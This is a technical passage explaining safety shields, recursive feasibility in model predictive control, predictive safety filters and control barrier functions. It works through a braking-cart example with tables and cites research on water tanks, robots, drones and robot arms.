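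Without the bit, a designer could model failures by allowing the brakes to fail at any step. The environment then wins from every moving state, because it can make the brakes keep failing until the cart reaches the wall, and the winning region shrinks to v = 0. A worst-case guarantee is therefore useful only if the designer can justify a limit on how bad the worst case is. If the brakes can fail at most k times, a counter replaces the bit, and the cart needs d ≥ v² + 2kv while all k failures are still possible. At top speed, each extra failure adds 2 metres to the required distance.

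### From a written rule to a game

Many safety rules depend on history in the same way. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "in the next step". A rule in this language is a safety rule if every violation becomes impossible to repair after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give two examples for a water tank. "The level should never fall below 1 litre" concerns only the present state. "Whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" also concerns the past, since a valve that opened a second ago may not close yet.

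To turn the second kind of rule into a set of safe states, a program translates it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. The automaton reads what happens at each step, changes state accordingly, and enters an error state if a step breaks the rule. For the valve, it has to record whether the valve is open or closed and how many more seconds it must stay that way (two, one or none). These six combinations serve the same purpose as the cart's memory bit.

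The tank in the example holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second, depending on demand. The valve must keep its position for three seconds after each change to limit wear. A learning program operates the valve and tries to use little energy, but it does not know in advance how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

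Alshiekh and colleagues describe the possible changes in water level with a second automaton, which they call an abstraction of the environment. They then take the product of the two automata, so each state of the game pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the abstraction, and both change together at every step. The product has 602 states, which matches six valve conditions times a hundred water levels, plus two special states. One special state represents a broken rule. The other, which they call a paradise state, represents behaviour that the abstraction excludes. The controller wins if the game reaches the paradise state, so the environment can't win by behaving in ways that the abstraction excludes.

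Solving this game gives two thresholds. The controller may not open the valve above level 93, because the valve then has to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flows out, which would raise the level from 94 to 100. It may not close the valve below level 4, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again. The safe actions also depend on the memory. At level 95 the controller may not open a closed valve, but it may leave an open one open for another second, because it can still close the valve in time.

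*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) applies the same construction to two robots in a row of six cells. The environment automaton tracks only the distance between the robots, which is enough to check the collision rule and keeps the game small. If the robots are in neighbouring cells and one proposes to move into the other's cell while the other stays put, the shield makes both stay. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

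### Why the shield always has an action to offer

Once the game is solved, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues permits in each state exactly the actions that lead to a state in the winning region. They prove two things about this shield.

The shield cannot deadlock, meaning that it never blocks every action. The game starts in the winning region, and every permitted action keeps it there. By the definition of that region, whatever the next observation is, at least one action leads to another winning state, so the shield can always permit an action. The rule's automaton can therefore enter its error state only after the tank does something that the abstraction excludes.

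The second is that the shield interferes as little as possible. If it blocks an action, the environment can force a violation from the resulting state using only behaviour that the abstraction allows, and because the rule is a safety rule, the violation comes after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an imaginary environment in which everything the abstraction allows has some chance of happening at each step. The learner's observations so far are consistent with both this environment and the real one. In the imaginary environment, the blocked action would carry a non-zero probability of a violation, whatever the learner did afterwards. A shield that must be correct in every environment that fits the abstraction therefore has to block the action.

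Both proofs are about the abstraction, so the second is weaker than the phrase "minimal interference" suggests. Suppose at least half a litre per second always flows out of the real tank. Three seconds with the valve open would then add at most 4.5 litres, so it would be safe to open the valve at level 94. The shield still forbids this because the abstraction allows the outflow to be zero. The first proof has a more dangerous limitation. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 can make the tank overflow, and the proof doesn't cover this case because the abstraction excludes such a high inflow.

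A shield of this kind blocks any action after which the environment could force a violation, however unlikely that violation is. Other shields, such as those in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), accept a small probability of violation. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a worst-case shield when the user sets the accepted probability to zero.

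### Rules that no controller can guarantee

The proof that the shield cannot deadlock assumes that the game starts in the winning region. If it starts outside, the environment can force a violation whatever the shield does, and logicians call the rule unrealizable. An unrealizable rule may still be satisfiable, which means that it holds in at least one possible course of events. A rule is realizable only if some strategy makes it hold whatever the environment does. For the cart whose brakes can fail once, "never hit the wall" is satisfiable from d = 20 at top speed, because the brakes may work, but it is realizable only from d = 24. To make the rule realizable, the designer can start the cart further away, weaken the rule, or justify a stronger assumption about the brakes.

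Running a robot many times and waiting for its shield to get stuck is an unreliable way to find unrealizable rules, as Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) show in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a wheeled robot that steers around obstacles using laser distance readings and chooses its turns and movements from a continuous range. Its shield enforced rules against collisions and against repeating a recent action in the same place, so that the robot would not go round in circles. A shield that stores a long history of actions can end up forbidding every action that the collision rules allow.

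Kim and colleagues varied the length of this memory and the fineness of the grid used to decide whether two actions count as the same. With a memory of 100 steps and the coarsest grid, the shield ran out of actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the same memory and the finest grid, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but a formal check proved that the rules were unrealizable, which means they left no action in some situation that the tests had not reached.

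Before the robot runs, the check treats its sensor readings and the shield's memory as values that the environment may set freely, and tests whether a permitted action exists for every combination of these values. This is stricter than requiring the robot to start in the winning region, because it covers combinations that might never occur, but it means the shield does not depend on where the robot starts. For rules about continuous quantities in general, the check may not terminate. Kim and colleagues show how to restrict the rules so that it always does.

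Their collision rules look only one step ahead, which is enough because the simulated robot has no momentum. It turns and then moves a chosen distance, so it can stay still by choosing zero. If a designer applied the same check to the cart with the rule "the next d must not be negative", it would fail, since no action satisfies the rule at d = 1 and v = 3. The designer would then know that the one-step filter is flawed, but would still have to compute the winning region to repair it.

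### Safe forever and never finished

A cart that stays parked 5 metres from the wall wins the safety game, even if its task is to deliver a parcel to the wall. Delivering the parcel is a second kind of property, which computer scientists call liveness, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Unlike with safety, no finite wait violates liveness, because the cart could still set off afterwards.

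*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that include both safety and liveness conditions. The rules are written in GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", a restricted form of temporal logic in which the controller must keep certain guarantees if the environment keeps certain assumptions. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include conditions that must hold again and again, forever. The restriction allows the winning region to be computed in polynomial time, whereas the time for unrestricted temporal logic grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule.

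The winning region for such a rule contains the states from which the controller can stay safe and still achieve its goals. A shield that keeps the robot in this region blocks actions that would make a goal unreachable, such as driving into a dead end with no room to turn. But Georgescu and colleagues point out that the shield does not force the robot to achieve its goals. The parked cart stays in the winning region because it could still deliver the parcel at any moment, so the shield never intervenes.

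Adding a goal can also make a realizable rule unrealizable. In one example from Georgescu and colleagues, a pump in a mine must run after the water gets high but must stay off after a sensor detects methane, because of the risk of an explosion. The original rule assumes that high water and methane never occur together, since no action would then satisfy both requirements. The repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted high water to be cleared eventually, but no controller can guarantee this if methane can persist forever. They had to add the assumption that two consecutive steps without methane will occur again and again. The realizability check revealed the need for this assumption, so an engineer can ask whether it is true of the mine.

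The other test case is *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. In the tests, the oxygen ran out faster than the rule assumed, so the submarine could no longer safely reach some depths. The repair program dropped the goals at those depths and kept the oxygen rule. The policy with the repaired shield never ran out of oxygen and scored 59 points on average. Policies trained without a shield, using two standard methods for respecting constraints, also never ran out but averaged only about 20 points. Each average comes from only five training runs, and the scores varied widely, but the results illustrate how a policy can satisfy a safety rule by attempting very little.

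A designer can force progress by turning it into a safety rule. "Deliver the parcel" is a liveness goal, but "deliver the parcel within 60 seconds" is a safety rule, because a missed deadline cannot be undone. This requires adding a clock to the game state and makes the winning region smaller. The ban on repeated actions that Kim and colleagues used works in a similar way. They tested it on a policy that they had deliberately deprived of its laser readings, which reached its target in 22% of runs and collided in the other 78%. Collision rules alone eliminated collisions, but the robot reached its target in only 40% of runs and spent many of the others moving back and forth until time ran out. The ban raised the success rate to 47%, and choosing the safe action closest to the proposed one raised it to 69%. In these last two versions, about 1% of runs again ended in a collision. Kim and colleagues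 attribute these collisions to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings and say that more laser sensors would prevent them.

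## Recursive feasibility in controllers that plan again at every step

A shield checks each action against a winning region computed in advance. Model predictive control (MPC) does much of the computation while the robot is running. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) traces the idea to a 1963 paper by Propoi. MPC first succeeded in the 1970s in chemical plants, where processes changed slowly enough for the computers of the time to keep up.

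### The planning problem

From the present state x, the controller looks for actions u(0), ..., u(N-1) that

minimise ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ... + ℓ(x(N-1), u(N-1)) + F(x(N))

subject to

x(0) = x

x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)) for i = 0, ..., N-1

x(i) in K and u(i) in U(x(i)) for i = 0, ..., N-1

x(N) in Z.

The number N is the horizon. The costs ℓ and F express the task, for example by penalising distance from a target. The plan has to end in the terminal set Z. If the designer adds no terminal constraint, the last state only has to obey the ordinary limits, so Z = K.

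A plan is feasible if it meets all these conditions, and a state is feasible if at least one feasible plan starts there. The optimisation has no solution from an infeasible state, so the controller has no action to send to the motors. In Grüne's definition, recursive feasibility holds on a set A of states if the planning problem has a solution from every state in A and the first action of the optimal plan keeps the state in A. A is then forward invariant under the policy of carrying out the first action of the optimal plan.

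### How a two-step horizon fails

If the cart's controller has a horizon of N = 2 and no terminal set, a plan only has to keep d ≥ 0 for two steps. At d = 13 and v = 4, one feasible plan is to brake to (6, 3) and then brake again to (1, 2). Every feasible plan starts with braking, because coasting leads to (5, 4), where even braking hits the wall. But from (6, 3), the next two steps use at least 5 + 3 = 8 quarter metres and the cart has only 6, so the controller has no feasible plan half a second after finding one.

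No controller could have saved the cart from (13, 4), because that state is not viable. A short horizon can also let the controller move the cart from a viable state to one that is not. At (16, 4), five plans satisfy the constraints. The last column of the table shows how far the final distance falls short of v², the distance the cart needs to stop.

| Plan from (16, 4) | After one step | After two steps | Distance covered | Shortfall |
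|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake, brake | (9, 3) | (4, 2) | 12 | 0 |
| brake, coast | (9, 3) | (3, 3) | 13 | 6 |
| brake, accelerate | (9, 3) | (2, 4) | 14 | 14 |
| coast, brake | (8, 4) | (1, 3) | 15 | 8 |
| coast, coast | (8, 4) | (0, 4) | 16 | 16 |

If the objective is to travel as far as possible, the best plan is to coast for two steps, which ends with the cart touching the wall at top speed. After the controller carries out the first step, the cart is at (8, 4), where no feasible two-step plan exists.

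### Ending the plan in an invariant set

The standard remedy is to choose as terminal set a controlled invariant set C inside K. The proof that this works turns one feasible plan into the next:

1. Suppose the controller has a feasible plan u(0), ..., u(N-1) that passes through x(0), ..., x(N), with x(N) in C.
2. The robot carries out u(0). If the model is exact, it arrives at x(1).
3. Drop u(0). The remaining actions still lead from x(1) to x(N), and every state on the way is still in K.
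4. Because C is controlled invariant, some available action ū takes the robot from x(N) to another state in C. Append it.
5. The new plan u(1), ..., u(N-1), ū has N actions, obeys every limit and ends in C, so it is feasible.

By induction, a robot that has a feasible plan at the start has one at every later step. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the same argument in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*. For the cart with N = 2 and C the set d ≥ v², the only feasible plan at (16, 4) is to brake twice, ending at (4, 2). After the first step the cart is at (9, 3). The controller keeps the second braking action and appends a third, which takes the cart from (4, 2) to (1, 1), also in C.

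The controller does not have to follow the shifted plan, and will usually find a better one. But if the optimisation does not finish in time, the robot can follow the shifted plan, provided the designer knows a rule for choosing ū. The proof only requires that some feasible plan exists at the next step, so a designer can study one time step at a time. *Once upon a time step* (2023) takes this approach to systems with disturbances and model errors, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for recursive feasibility.

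Wabersich and colleagues point out that the set of feasible states is controlled invariant, so a designer who knows only a small invariant set gets a larger one without having to describe it explicitly. Lengthening the horizon can enlarge this set but never shrink it, because appending one more action turns any N-step plan into an (N+1)-step plan. Without a terminal set, the feasible set is K_N from the deletion method, which can only get smaller as the horizon grows.

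### Choosing the terminal set

The simplest invariant sets consist of states in which the robot can stand still. For the cart, the designer can require every plan to end at v = 0. For N = 2, the table shows the smallest distance from which a plan exists under this choice and two others.

| Speed v | No terminal set | Full stop | End in d ≥ v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
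| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | no plan | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | no plan | 16 |

If every two-step plan must end in a full stop, the cart cannot start faster than 2 m/s, because it can lose only 1 m/s per step. After the first step of any plan, it must be able to stop in the one that remains. It therefore has to brake at once from 2 m/s, and from then on the controller never lets it exceed 1 m/s, however far away the wall is. The terminal set d ≥ v² recovers every viable state, even with a horizon of one step. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for robot arms. Resting states are easy to find, but requiring plans to end in them makes the robot slow, while larger invariant sets are hard to compute for most robots.

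A designer who has a large invariant set C can require the first predicted state to be in it, instead of the last. If x(1) must be in C, the robot is in C after every step, so it always has another action that keeps it there. In *Strongly Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues develop both versions for linear systems whose constraints hold with a specified probability. They find that constraining the first state gives the largest feasible set of any admissible policy. However, planning then no longer enlarges C, so this version is of little use with a small set such as the resting states.

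### When a long horizon is enough

Many designers prefer to leave out the terminal set and plan further ahead. For the cart, a horizon of five steps is enough, because the plan must obey the limit for four more steps after the first, and only viable states allow that. A horizon of four is too short. From (23, 4) the cart can coast once and then brake three times, passing through (15, 4), (8, 3), (3, 2) and (0, 1). All four states obey the limit, but (15, 4) is not viable, and no four-step plan that starts there obeys the limit throughout.

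The same reasoning applies to any robot whose feasible sets stop changing once the horizon reaches some N₀. A horizon of N₀ + 1 then guarantees recursive feasibility, whichever feasible plan the controller picks. Grüne lists this condition among the ways to do without a terminal set, but notes that it is hard to verify.

Another way to guarantee recursive feasibility is through the cost. Suppose the cost penalises distance from a resting state, and some region around that state is controlled invariant. The designer must know that the region exists, but doesn't need to compute it. The cost draws the plans into the region, and Grüne reports that the recursively feasible sets become arbitrarily large as the horizon grows. *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, by Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, makes this precise for linear systems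 with quadratic costs and convex constraints. For any closed and bounded set strictly inside the viability kernel, there is a horizon long enough that a robot starting anywhere in the set stays safe and is brought to the resting state. Their *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* extends the approach to nonlinear systems, under an assumption about how well the controller can steer near the resting state.

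These theorems guarantee only that a sufficient horizon exists. Its length depends on how close to the edge of the kernel the robot has to operate, and Lunardi and colleagues point out that this length is generally unknown, as is whether a computer could plan that far ahead fast enough. A controller without a terminal set still depends on invariance because, as Kerrigan's *Robust constraint satisfaction* points out, a system can satisfy its constraints for all time only if it starts inside an invariant set.

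### Optimal plans and merely feasible plans

Grüne's definition concerns only the optimal plan, so whether a controller is recursively feasible can depend on its objective. If the two-step cart without a terminal set has an objective that penalises speed instead of rewarding distance, the best plan brakes whenever the cart is moving. Braking from any viable state leads to another viable state, so the kernel meets Grüne's definition. With the same constraints and horizon, the distance objective drove the cart from (16, 4) into a doomed state.

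A stronger property, often called strong feasibility, requires the problem to stay feasible after the first action of any feasible plan. This matters because a solver may stop before it reaches the optimum, and engineers retune the objective function after they have checked the constraints. The shift-and-append proof does not depend on the objective function, so an invariant terminal set guarantees strong feasibility.

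For controllers without such a set, researchers have developed tests of recursive feasibility. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2001), in *Robust feasibility in model predictive control*, give tests for linear systems with disturbances. These tests cover both optimal and suboptimal actions. Löfberg's *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) uses bilevel programming, which places one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem is to find a feasible state from which the controller's choice leads to an infeasible one, and the inner problem is to compute that choice.

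To search for infeasible states, the program must express "no plan exists" as a condition it can solve for. Farkas' lemma provides this condition by stating that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights, is a contradiction. For example, if the cart is at (6, 3) and its next two actions are a₀ and a₁, its distance after two steps is -6 - 3a₀ - a₁, which must be at least 0. The brakes also require a₀ + 1 ≥ 0 and a₁ + 1 ≥ 0. Adding three times the first brake condition and once the second to the distance condition gives -2 ≥ 0, so no two-step plan exists.

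Some papers assume recursive feasibility instead of proving it. Zhou and Tzoumas (2023), in *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems*, present an algorithm for systems such as a hovering drone in unpredictable wind. At each step, the algorithm chooses only from controller settings that keep the next state within the limits for every allowed gust. Its safety guarantee assumes that at least one such setting always exists. For the cart, the corresponding assumption fails at (1, 3).

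Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, train a neural network to replace the online optimisation. Their proof assumes that every starting state in their safety set has a sequence of actions that satisfies the safety condition. They design the training to meet this assumption, but training cannot create a safe sequence for a state that has none, so someone still has to show that the set contains no such states.

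### Softening the terminal constraint

A gust or a small model error can push a robot into a state from which no feasible plan exists. Engineers often soften the constraints so that the solver can find a plan from every state, though the plan may end outside the terminal set. A slack variable s ≥ 0 measures how far outside it ends, and the cost function includes a penalty w·s.

If w is too small, the controller will trade safety for performance. Suppose the cart is at (16, 4) and the controller maximises the distance covered minus w times the shortfall in the earlier table. With w = 0.3, braking twice scores 12, while coasting and then braking scores 15 - 0.3 × 8 = 12.6. The controller therefore coasts into a doomed state, even though braking twice has no shortfall. At (16, 4), any w above 3/8 makes it brake.

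A penalty large enough to rule out such trades is called exact. In convex problems, as Schoellig and colleagues explain, an exact penalty makes the softened problem return the original solution whenever one exists. With an exact penalty, an invariant terminal set and a perfect model, softening therefore doesn't weaken the original controller's safety guarantee. That guarantee doesn't apply when the robot is already outside the feasible set, which is the situation engineers added the slack to handle.

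Suppose the cart starts at (15, 4), a quarter of a metre too close to the wall to stop, and the controller softens the wall and terminal constraints with a very heavy penalty on slack. It plans to brake twice and end at (3, 2), with a slack of 1. At the next step it plans to end at (0, 1), again with a slack of 1. The slack is still 1 when the plan ends a quarter of a metre beyond the face of the wall. A collision is certain from the start, but the solver returns an answer every time and the small, constant slack does not reveal the problem. Wabersich and colleagues warn that slack variables need not go to zero as the robot moves, so the robot may never return to the feasible set.

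Lunardi and colleagues also point out that engineers often have only an approximation of an invariant set. Even with a perfect model, this approximation can make the hard terminal constraint impossible to satisfy, while the soft one lets the robot drift out of the set and eventually break a limit.

### Sets that the robot may leave for a few steps

Lunardi and colleagues show that the set does not have to be invariant if the controller uses it differently. Let Bₘ(S) be the set of states from which the robot can reach S in exactly m steps without leaving the constraint set. S is controlled invariant when it lies inside B₁(S). They call S m-step control invariant when it lies inside Bₘ(S), which means that from every state in S the robot can be back in S exactly m steps later. It may leave S in between, but it must stay in the constraint set.

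The one-second rule d ≥ 4v, which left a filter stuck at (16, 4), defines a 4-step control invariant set. From any state that satisfies the rule, the cart can brake to a stop within four steps and wait, and every resting state satisfies the rule.

Their theorems use several versions of this property for a controller with horizon N.

| Property of S | Condition |
|---|---|
| up-to-N-step control invariant | S lies inside Bₘ(S) for a single m from 1 to N |
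| within-N-step control invariant | each state in S lies in Bₘ(S) for some m from 1 to N, which may differ between states |
| back-and-forth-N-step control invariant | for some m from 0 to N-1, Bₘ(S) lies inside B_N(S) |
| back-and-forth-within-N-step control invariant | for some m from 0 to N-1, each state in Bₘ(S) also lies in Bⱼ(S) for some j from m+1 to N |

Every controlled invariant set has all four properties. An example shows how three control schemes use them. Let S contain only (16, 4), (4, 2) and (0, 0), and let N = 2. Two steps of braking take the cart from (16, 4) to (4, 2), and two more take it to (0, 0), where it can stay, so S is 2-step control invariant. S is not controlled invariant, because the cart passes through (9, 3), which is outside S, on the way from (16, 4) to (4, 2).

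A controller with a **hard terminal constraint** requires x(N) to be in S. At (16, 4) it plans to reach (4, 2), but after one step, at (9, 3), no two-step plan ends in S, so recursive feasibility fails. The controller keeps following its old plan to (4, 2), where it finds a new plan ending at (0, 0). Lunardi and colleagues prove that this scheme never breaks a limit if S is back-and-forth-N-step control invariant. As the robot follows its last plan, it passes through a state that is m steps from S, for the m in the definition, and a new N-step plan must exist from that state. However, the robot may follow an old plan for up to N steps without being able to revise it.

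In the **receding-constraint** scheme, once the controller finds a plan that ends in S, it imposes a hard constraint that the cart be in S at the time that plan ends. That time is one step closer each time the controller plans again. The controller also adds a soft constraint that each new plan end in S. At (9, 3), the hard constraint requires the cart to be in S one step later, which it can achieve by braking to (4, 2). The soft constraint is violated at (9, 3), but at (4, 2) the controller can satisfy it by planning to stop at (0, 0), and the hard constraint then moves to the end of this new plan. The scheme is recursively feasible if S is up-to-N-step control invariant and the penalty for violating the soft constraint is exact.

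**Parallel constraints.** The controller solves N problems at once, each requiring the robot to be in S at a different step of the plan, and uses the solution that reaches S latest. At (9, 3), the problem that requires x(1) to be in S has a solution, but the one for x(2) does not. This scheme is recursively feasible under the weakest condition in the table, the back-and-forth-within-N-step property. The number of steps left until the planned visit to S falls by at most one per time step. Whenever it falls to the m in that property's definition, a plan with a later visit exists, so the controller always has a plan that reaches S.

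Lunardi and colleagues now correct the claim in their 2024 paper on the receding constraint that recursive feasibility holds for every within-N-step set. The old proof assumed that the controller keeps aiming for the same state in S, but each new plan can aim for a different one. Suppose N = 3 and the controller first aims for a state that allows a return to S in exactly two steps. Just before it could use that return, it switches to a state that allows a return only in one step, but by then it is too late for a one-step return. Switching does no harm if all states in S share the same return time, so the new theorem requires an up-to-N-step set.

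The original claim may be easier to defend than the correction suggests. Any state that the controller can switch to later was also reachable earlier. If that state allowed a one-step return, a solver with an exact penalty would have found the return when it was due. The scenario therefore seems to arise only if the solver misses the best plan, but this is a realistic concern when a nonlinear robot has milliseconds to plan.

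Computing a set that provably has one of these properties is as hard as computing an invariant set. Lunardi and colleagues favor the wider definitions because an approximate set is more likely to satisfy them. In simulations of a robot arm, their schemes failed less often than a soft terminal constraint when the horizon was short.

They also describe a fallback that requires only a set S from which the robot can always come to rest within a known number of steps. S need not be invariant. If planning fails, the robot follows its last plan towards S while a second processor computes a stopping trajectory from the point where the robot will reach S. The robot stays within its limits as long as the model is exact and the computation finishes before the robot reaches S.

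### Filtering another policy's actions

A predictive safety filter uses the same planning problem to check the actions of another policy, such as a neural network or a human operator. Instead of a task cost, it minimises the difference between the proposed action and the first action of the plan:

minimise ‖u(0) - u_proposed‖, subject to the same constraints, with x(N) in a controlled invariant set.

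The filter passes the proposed action through unchanged if some feasible plan begins with it. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that begins a feasible plan. The policy's proposal changes the objective at every step, so the filter needs strong feasibility, which the shift-and-append proof establishes. Once the filter has found one feasible plan, it can always find an action that begins another, however bad the proposals are.

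The robot might never carry out the rest of the plan. Wabersich and colleagues describe it as a backup, which the filter replaces at the next step, so the robot can stay outside the terminal set indefinitely as long as it could still get there. The backup can therefore be much simpler than the task; for a racing drone, it might only need to bring the drone to a hover.

For the cart, suppose the filter has a horizon of five steps and requires each plan to end at rest. At (24, 4) it lets the policy coast, because coasting takes the cart to (16, 4), from which it can stop in four steps. At (16, 4) it makes the cart brake. Like the filter of Kalisiak and van de Panne, this filter permits exactly the actions that lead to viable states, but its designer doesn't have to compute the viability kernel. The designer only needs to know that a cart at rest can stay at rest. However, the robot has to solve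 an optimisation problem at every step. Schoellig and colleagues note that for nonlinear robots this problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver can fail to find a plan even when one exists.

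## From a safe set to permitted actions, and why separate rules can conflict

A predictive safety filter has to find a plan before it can approve an action. If the designer already has a controlled invariant set C, the filter only has to compute the next state. The permitted actions in state x are the actions u in U(x) for which f(x, u) is in C. For the cart and its viability kernel, d ≥ v², the table shows the minimum distance from the wall, in metres, at which the cart may take each action.

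| Speed (m/s) | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not available | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | not available |

At 2 m/s the cart may brake if it has at least 1 metre left, coast if it has at least 2 metres and accelerate if it has at least 3.5 metres. If it accelerates with 3.5 metres left (d = 14), it covers 5 quarter metres and reaches v = 3 with d = 9, which is exactly its stopping distance at that speed.

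A smaller invariant set permits fewer actions. With the largest invariant set that respects the one-second gap, the cart at 2 m/s may brake if the distance is at least 2 metres, coast if it is at least 3 and accelerate if it is at least 4.5. The kernel contains every invariant set inside the constraint set, so none of these sets permits an action that the kernel forbids.

### Acting at the boundary or before it

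A filter that uses the kernel's list doesn't interfere until the last possible moment, and then it brakes at full strength. To make it act earlier, the designer can limit how much of its safety margin the cart may use up in one step. Let h = d - v² be the margin in quarter metres. Braking leaves h unchanged, coasting reduces it by 2v and accelerating reduces it by 4v + 2. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, use the condition

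h(next state) ≥ (1 - c) h(present state), with c above 0 and at most 1.

With c = 1, the next state only has to be in the kernel. With c = 1/2, the cart may use at most half of its remaining margin in a step. The next table compares the two filters when the policy always coasts and the cart starts at top speed, 10 metres from the wall.

| Time (s) | c = 1: distance (m), speed (m/s) | c = 1/2: distance (m), speed (m/s) |
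|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| 0.5 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |
| 1.0 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| 1.5 | 4, 4 | 4.25, 3 |
| 2.0 | 2.25, 3 | 3, 2 |
| 2.5 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 3.0 | 0.25, 1 | 1.25, 1 |
| 3.5 | 0, 0 | 0.75, 1 |
| 4.0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

The first filter starts braking at 4 metres and stops the cart against the wall. The second starts at 6 metres, spreads the braking out and stops the cart half a metre short. It is also more restrictive, since at 2 m/s it lets the cart accelerate only when the wall is at least 6 metres away, compared with 3.5 metres for the first filter.

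In continuous time the contrast is sharper, because a robot strictly inside the kernel can take any action for a short enough time without leaving. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) simulated a blimp flying among spherical obstacles under a controller that ignored them. They tested several filters with the same computed safe set, so the filters differed only in when and how they acted. The filter that switched to an avoidance manoeuvre at the boundary made the controls jump between extremes. The blimp also slightly entered the obstacles, because the grid and time step made the filter switch a little late. A filter that limited how fast the safety margin could shrink kept the blimp clear of the obstacles, but when its setting was very cautious, the blimp took a long, winding route to its goal.

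Intervening early can also reduce total intervention. The usual filter makes the smallest possible correction at each step, which may leave the robot needing larger corrections later. Autenrieb and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate those later corrections and simulated a quadrotor flying past two obstacles from 100 starting points. Total intervention, measured as the sum of squared corrections, fell by about half. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead did slightly better but took about eight times as long to compute each action. Errors in the network can't make the quadrotor unsafe in the model, because the filter uses the network's estimate only to choose among actions that already satisfy the safety condition.

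### The control barrier function condition

The continuous-time version of the margin condition defines a control barrier function (CBF). Suppose the state changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is now the drift without any action and g describes the effect of the action. Let S be the set where h(x) ≥ 0. Then h is a CBF if

for every x in S there is some u in U with ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ -γh(x).

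The left side is the rate at which h changes, and the gain γ > 0 controls how fast h may fall. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but at h = 0 it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. If the robot always takes an action that satisfies the inequality, then under standard smoothness assumptions h stays at or above h(0)e^(-γt), so it never becomes negative. Some definitions replace γh with another increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0, or also require the condition outside S. S must also lie inside the constraint set, or the robot could stay in S and still break a rule.

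Given a proposed action, the filter finds the closest action that satisfies the condition by solving

minimise ½‖u - u_proposed‖² over u in U

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ -γh(x).

If the limits on u are also linear, this is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. A computer can solve it quickly enough to do so at every control step.

If the cart's maximum braking is b m/s², the distance left over after a full stop is h = D - V²/(2b). This margin changes at the rate -V - Va/b, which is zero under full braking (a = -b), as it was for b = 2. Zero is at least -γh wherever h ≥ 0, so full braking is always permitted there while the cart is moving, and at rest the cart can stay where it is. Therefore, h is a valid CBF for every γ > 0.

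While the cart is moving, the condition can be rearranged as

a ≤ b(γh/V - 1).

With b = 2 and γ = 1, a cart 2 metres from the wall at 2 m/s has h = 1 and must satisfy a ≤ -1. If the policy outputs coasting, the quadratic program replaces it with braking at half strength. At h = 0 the constraint becomes a ≤ -2, which means full braking.

The program selects only the present action, so it can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can create new resting points, even when the original controller would have brought the robot to its goal from anywhere. The robot returns to some of these points from nearby states, so a small push won't free it.

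### Writing the condition down does not make it achievable

The simpler function h = D, the distance to the wall, is not a valid barrier function. Its rate of change is -V, so the condition becomes V ≤ γD. This does not contain the action a, because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later. With γ = 1, a cart 1 metre from the wall at 4 m/s therefore fails the condition whatever action it takes.

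The standard repair, a high-order CBF, treats V ≤ γD as a new limit and applies the barrier condition to γD - V with a second gain. The action now appears in the condition, but the brakes may still be too weak to satisfy it. When V = γD, the cart must brake at γV or harder to stay within the new limit. With γ = 1, this limit is the one-second rule that left the filter stuck earlier. At 4 m/s the cart would have to brake at 4 m/s², twice what it can do. With γ = 1/2, the brakes are just strong enough, but the cart must stay at least two seconds from the wall. At top speed that is 8 metres, twice its stopping distance.

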